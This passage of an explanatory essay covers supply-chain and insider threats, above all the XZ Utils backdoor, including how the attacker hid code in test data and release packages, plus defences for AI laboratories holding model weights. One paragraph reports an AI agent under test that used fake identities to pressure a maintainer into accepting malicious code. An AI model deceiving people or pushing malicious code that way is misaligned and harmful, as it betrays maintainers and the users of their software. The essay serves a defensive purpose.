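Contractors are a weak point because the company that grants access often leaves the hiring to somebody else. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Lyngaas that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for these workers and claim to have checked them. In July 2026 an FBI official disclosed that a North Korean had worked remotely for a US federal agency. It is unclear whether the worker was a direct employee or a contractor, but experts thought a contractor more likely, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe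 Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*. A laboratory that accepts an agency's references could still insist on meeting each contractor before issuing an account.

In-person checks can fail too. According to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning with other governments, stand-ins increasingly meet employers face to face to win their trust. An employer that becomes less cautious after one meeting may be worse off than one that stays cautious and never meets the worker.

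### How Jia Tan gained control of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of open-source tools for compressing data, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the maintenance alongside his other commitments, and few users had heard of him.

An account called Jia Tan sent its first small improvement to the project in October 2021. More followed, including bug fixes and tests, and Collin accepted them because they were useful. He had no reason to ask for proof of identity, since open-source projects usually judge a change by reading it, and many contributors use names that nobody has verified.

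In spring 2022, users calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began to complain on the project's public mailing list that progress was too slow, and they pressed Collin to hand over some control. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and was not paid for the work, and that Jia Tan had been helping him and might take on a larger role. The complaints continued. Neither complainant has any known history outside these exchanges, so many researchers suspect that they worked with Jia Tan or were the same person, but nobody has proved it.

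By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish new versions. In February 2024, more than two years after the first contribution, Jia Tan released a version containing a backdoor, a hidden way into a computer. On some Linux systems it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the service that administrators use to log in remotely. The attacker disguised part of the malicious code as test data and put another part only in the packaged release, where people reading the project's public code would not see it. Jia Tan and at least one other account then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version.

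Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also develops the PostgreSQL database, was measuring the database's speed when he noticed that remote logins to his test machine were taking about half a second longer than before and using too much processing power. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. The backdoor had reached mainly testing and development versions of Linux, and distributors quickly withdrew it. If he had missed it, it could have reached the stable versions that companies run on their servers within months.

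Freund did not work on XZ Utils and was not checking its contributors. He might never have looked if the backdoor had been faster. It is still not publicly known who controlled the Jia Tan account. Many security researchers suspect a government, but they are inferring this from the attacker's patience and skill.

### When good conduct is the method of attack

A remote worker with a stolen identity has to hide who they are when hired, and a well-designed identity check can expose the lie. Jia Tan hardly needed an identity, having earned trust in the XZ Utils project by contributing work. A reference check would not have helped either, because Collin would honestly have given an excellent reference.

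| Check | Worker with a stolen identity | Jia Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal record search | Clears the victim of the theft | Finds nothing, if the name is invented |
| Passport check in person | Exposes the worker, unless a good stand-in attends | Exposes an invented name, but not an agent with a genuine passport |
| Review of past work | May expose a copied or invented career | Finds useful public code |
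| Long trial period | May reveal that several people share the job | Lets the attacker earn more trust |
| Independent approval of changes | Limits what the worker can do alone | May expose the malicious code |

A trial period detects malicious people only if they behave worse than honest ones during it. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 new contributors to a project is malicious. After two years, suppose 10% of the honest newcomers are still doing good work, because most lose interest, but 80% of the infiltrators are, because they are paid to stay. By Bayes' theorem, about 1 in 126 of the remaining contributors would be malicious, so each would be about eight times as likely to be malicious as a newcomer.

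Over 99% of the long-serving contributors in this example are still honest, so a maintainer would be wrong to distrust people for being diligent. A maintainer choosing a successor can also tell from contributors' work that they can write good code, but not what they will do once nobody reviews their work.

Apparent support from other users is also weak evidence. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Incident Report* that an AI agent under test had used fake identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code, and that the maintainer refused. If software can pose as the impatient users, an attacker no longer needs the months of human effort that the complaints to Collin presumably took. A maintainer should give little weight to demands from accounts with no history, however many there are.

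### What would have stopped the backdoor

**Two-person approval** would have required someone else to approve each version of XZ Utils before Jia Tan published it. Frontier laboratories have enough staff for such a rule, and the Security Level 5 draft requires it for model weights. A project with one exhausted volunteer often has no second person, and if it recruits one from among its active contributors, it may pick another of the attacker's accounts. The approver would also have to examine the released package, because part of the XZ Utils backdoor was missing from the public code.

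Limits on release rights address that gap more directly. A project can let contributors change the code without letting them publish it, and have an automated system build each release from the public version. Other people can then repeat the build and confirm that they get the same result. This takes some technical work to set up but little effort afterwards, and it doesn't require judging anyone's character. It would have removed one of the places where Jia Tan hid malicious code, though a capable attacker would have looked for another.

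Collin might have resisted the pressure from the complaints more easily if he had been paid to work on XZ Utils, or if a foundation had offered him an experienced assistant. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security could pay for this kind of help. Funding gives maintainers more time for review, but it does not identify contributors who are lying. A funder who rewarded the most active contributor to XZ Utils in 2023 might have chosen Jia Tan. Payment requires a bank account, which investigators can trace, although North Korean workers have easily obtained accounts through accomplices.

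Identity verification would have forced whoever controlled Jia Tan to produce a real person. A lone criminal might have given up, but a government could have sent an officer with a genuine passport in any name, and Collin might have trusted Jia Tan more after a successful meeting. Verification would also have done little to stop the complaints, because users don't need special rights to post on a mailing list.

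### The case for anonymous volunteers

Many honest volunteers have good reasons to hide their names. A programmer who works on privacy tools under an authoritarian government may risk arrest. Others are avoiding a stalker, or an employer that claims ownership of code they write in their spare time. A project that demanded a passport from everyone would lose some of these volunteers and their fixes, and almost everyone it lost would be harmless.

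Projects can avoid most of this harm by basing the identity requirement on what a person can do. An anonymous stranger can safely suggest a change if somebody reliable reviews it, but few people need permission to publish a new version to millions of computers. A foundation could verify those few privately and let them keep using pseudonyms in public. Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, has long done something similar. Existing developers usually confirm a new developer's identity, often by meeting them and looking at an official document.

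Private verification carries its own risk, because the foundation would hold a list linking pseudonyms to real names that a government could demand or a thief could steal. A volunteer with good reason to fear their government might sensibly refuse to be on it, so a project should offer another route, such as publishing their work only through two verified colleagues. Nobody can force a project to adopt these rules. Collin owed his users nothing, and a maintainer who finds new requirements too burdensome can quit.

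### Code that an AI laboratory did not write

AI developers train and run models on servers that use Linux and much other open-source software. Suppose the servers holding the imaginary laboratory's model weights run 1,000 open-source packages, and three people can publish new versions of each. The laboratory has cut its list of weight custodians to 200, but 3,000 outsiders can change the software on the same machines. If 1 in 1,000 people in each group were malicious, we would expect 3 among the outsiders and 0.2 among the custodians. The real numbers are unknown. A malicious maintainer would also have to get past the laboratory's other defences, but its staff vetting would not cover any of the outsiders.

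The laboratory could not realistically investigate 3,000 volunteers in dozens of countries, most of whom have never agreed to work for it. It can remove packages that its servers don't need, which reduces the number of people it has to trust. It can also wait before installing new versions. A two-month delay would have kept out the XZ Utils backdoor, which Freund exposed five weeks after its release. But the delay would also postpone repairs to known flaws, so the laboratory would have to let urgent repairs through sooner, and an attacker could label a malicious release as urgent.

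Restricting network connections would help even if a bad update got through. The XZ Utils backdoor worked only if the attacker could reach the login service, so it would have been much harder to use on a server that accepted connections only from a few internal machines. The laboratory could also pay one of its engineers to spend a day a week reviewing changes to the packages it depends on most. A tired maintainer would get help from someone whose identity and employer are easy to confirm, and the laboratory would have at least one reviewer it had vetted itself.
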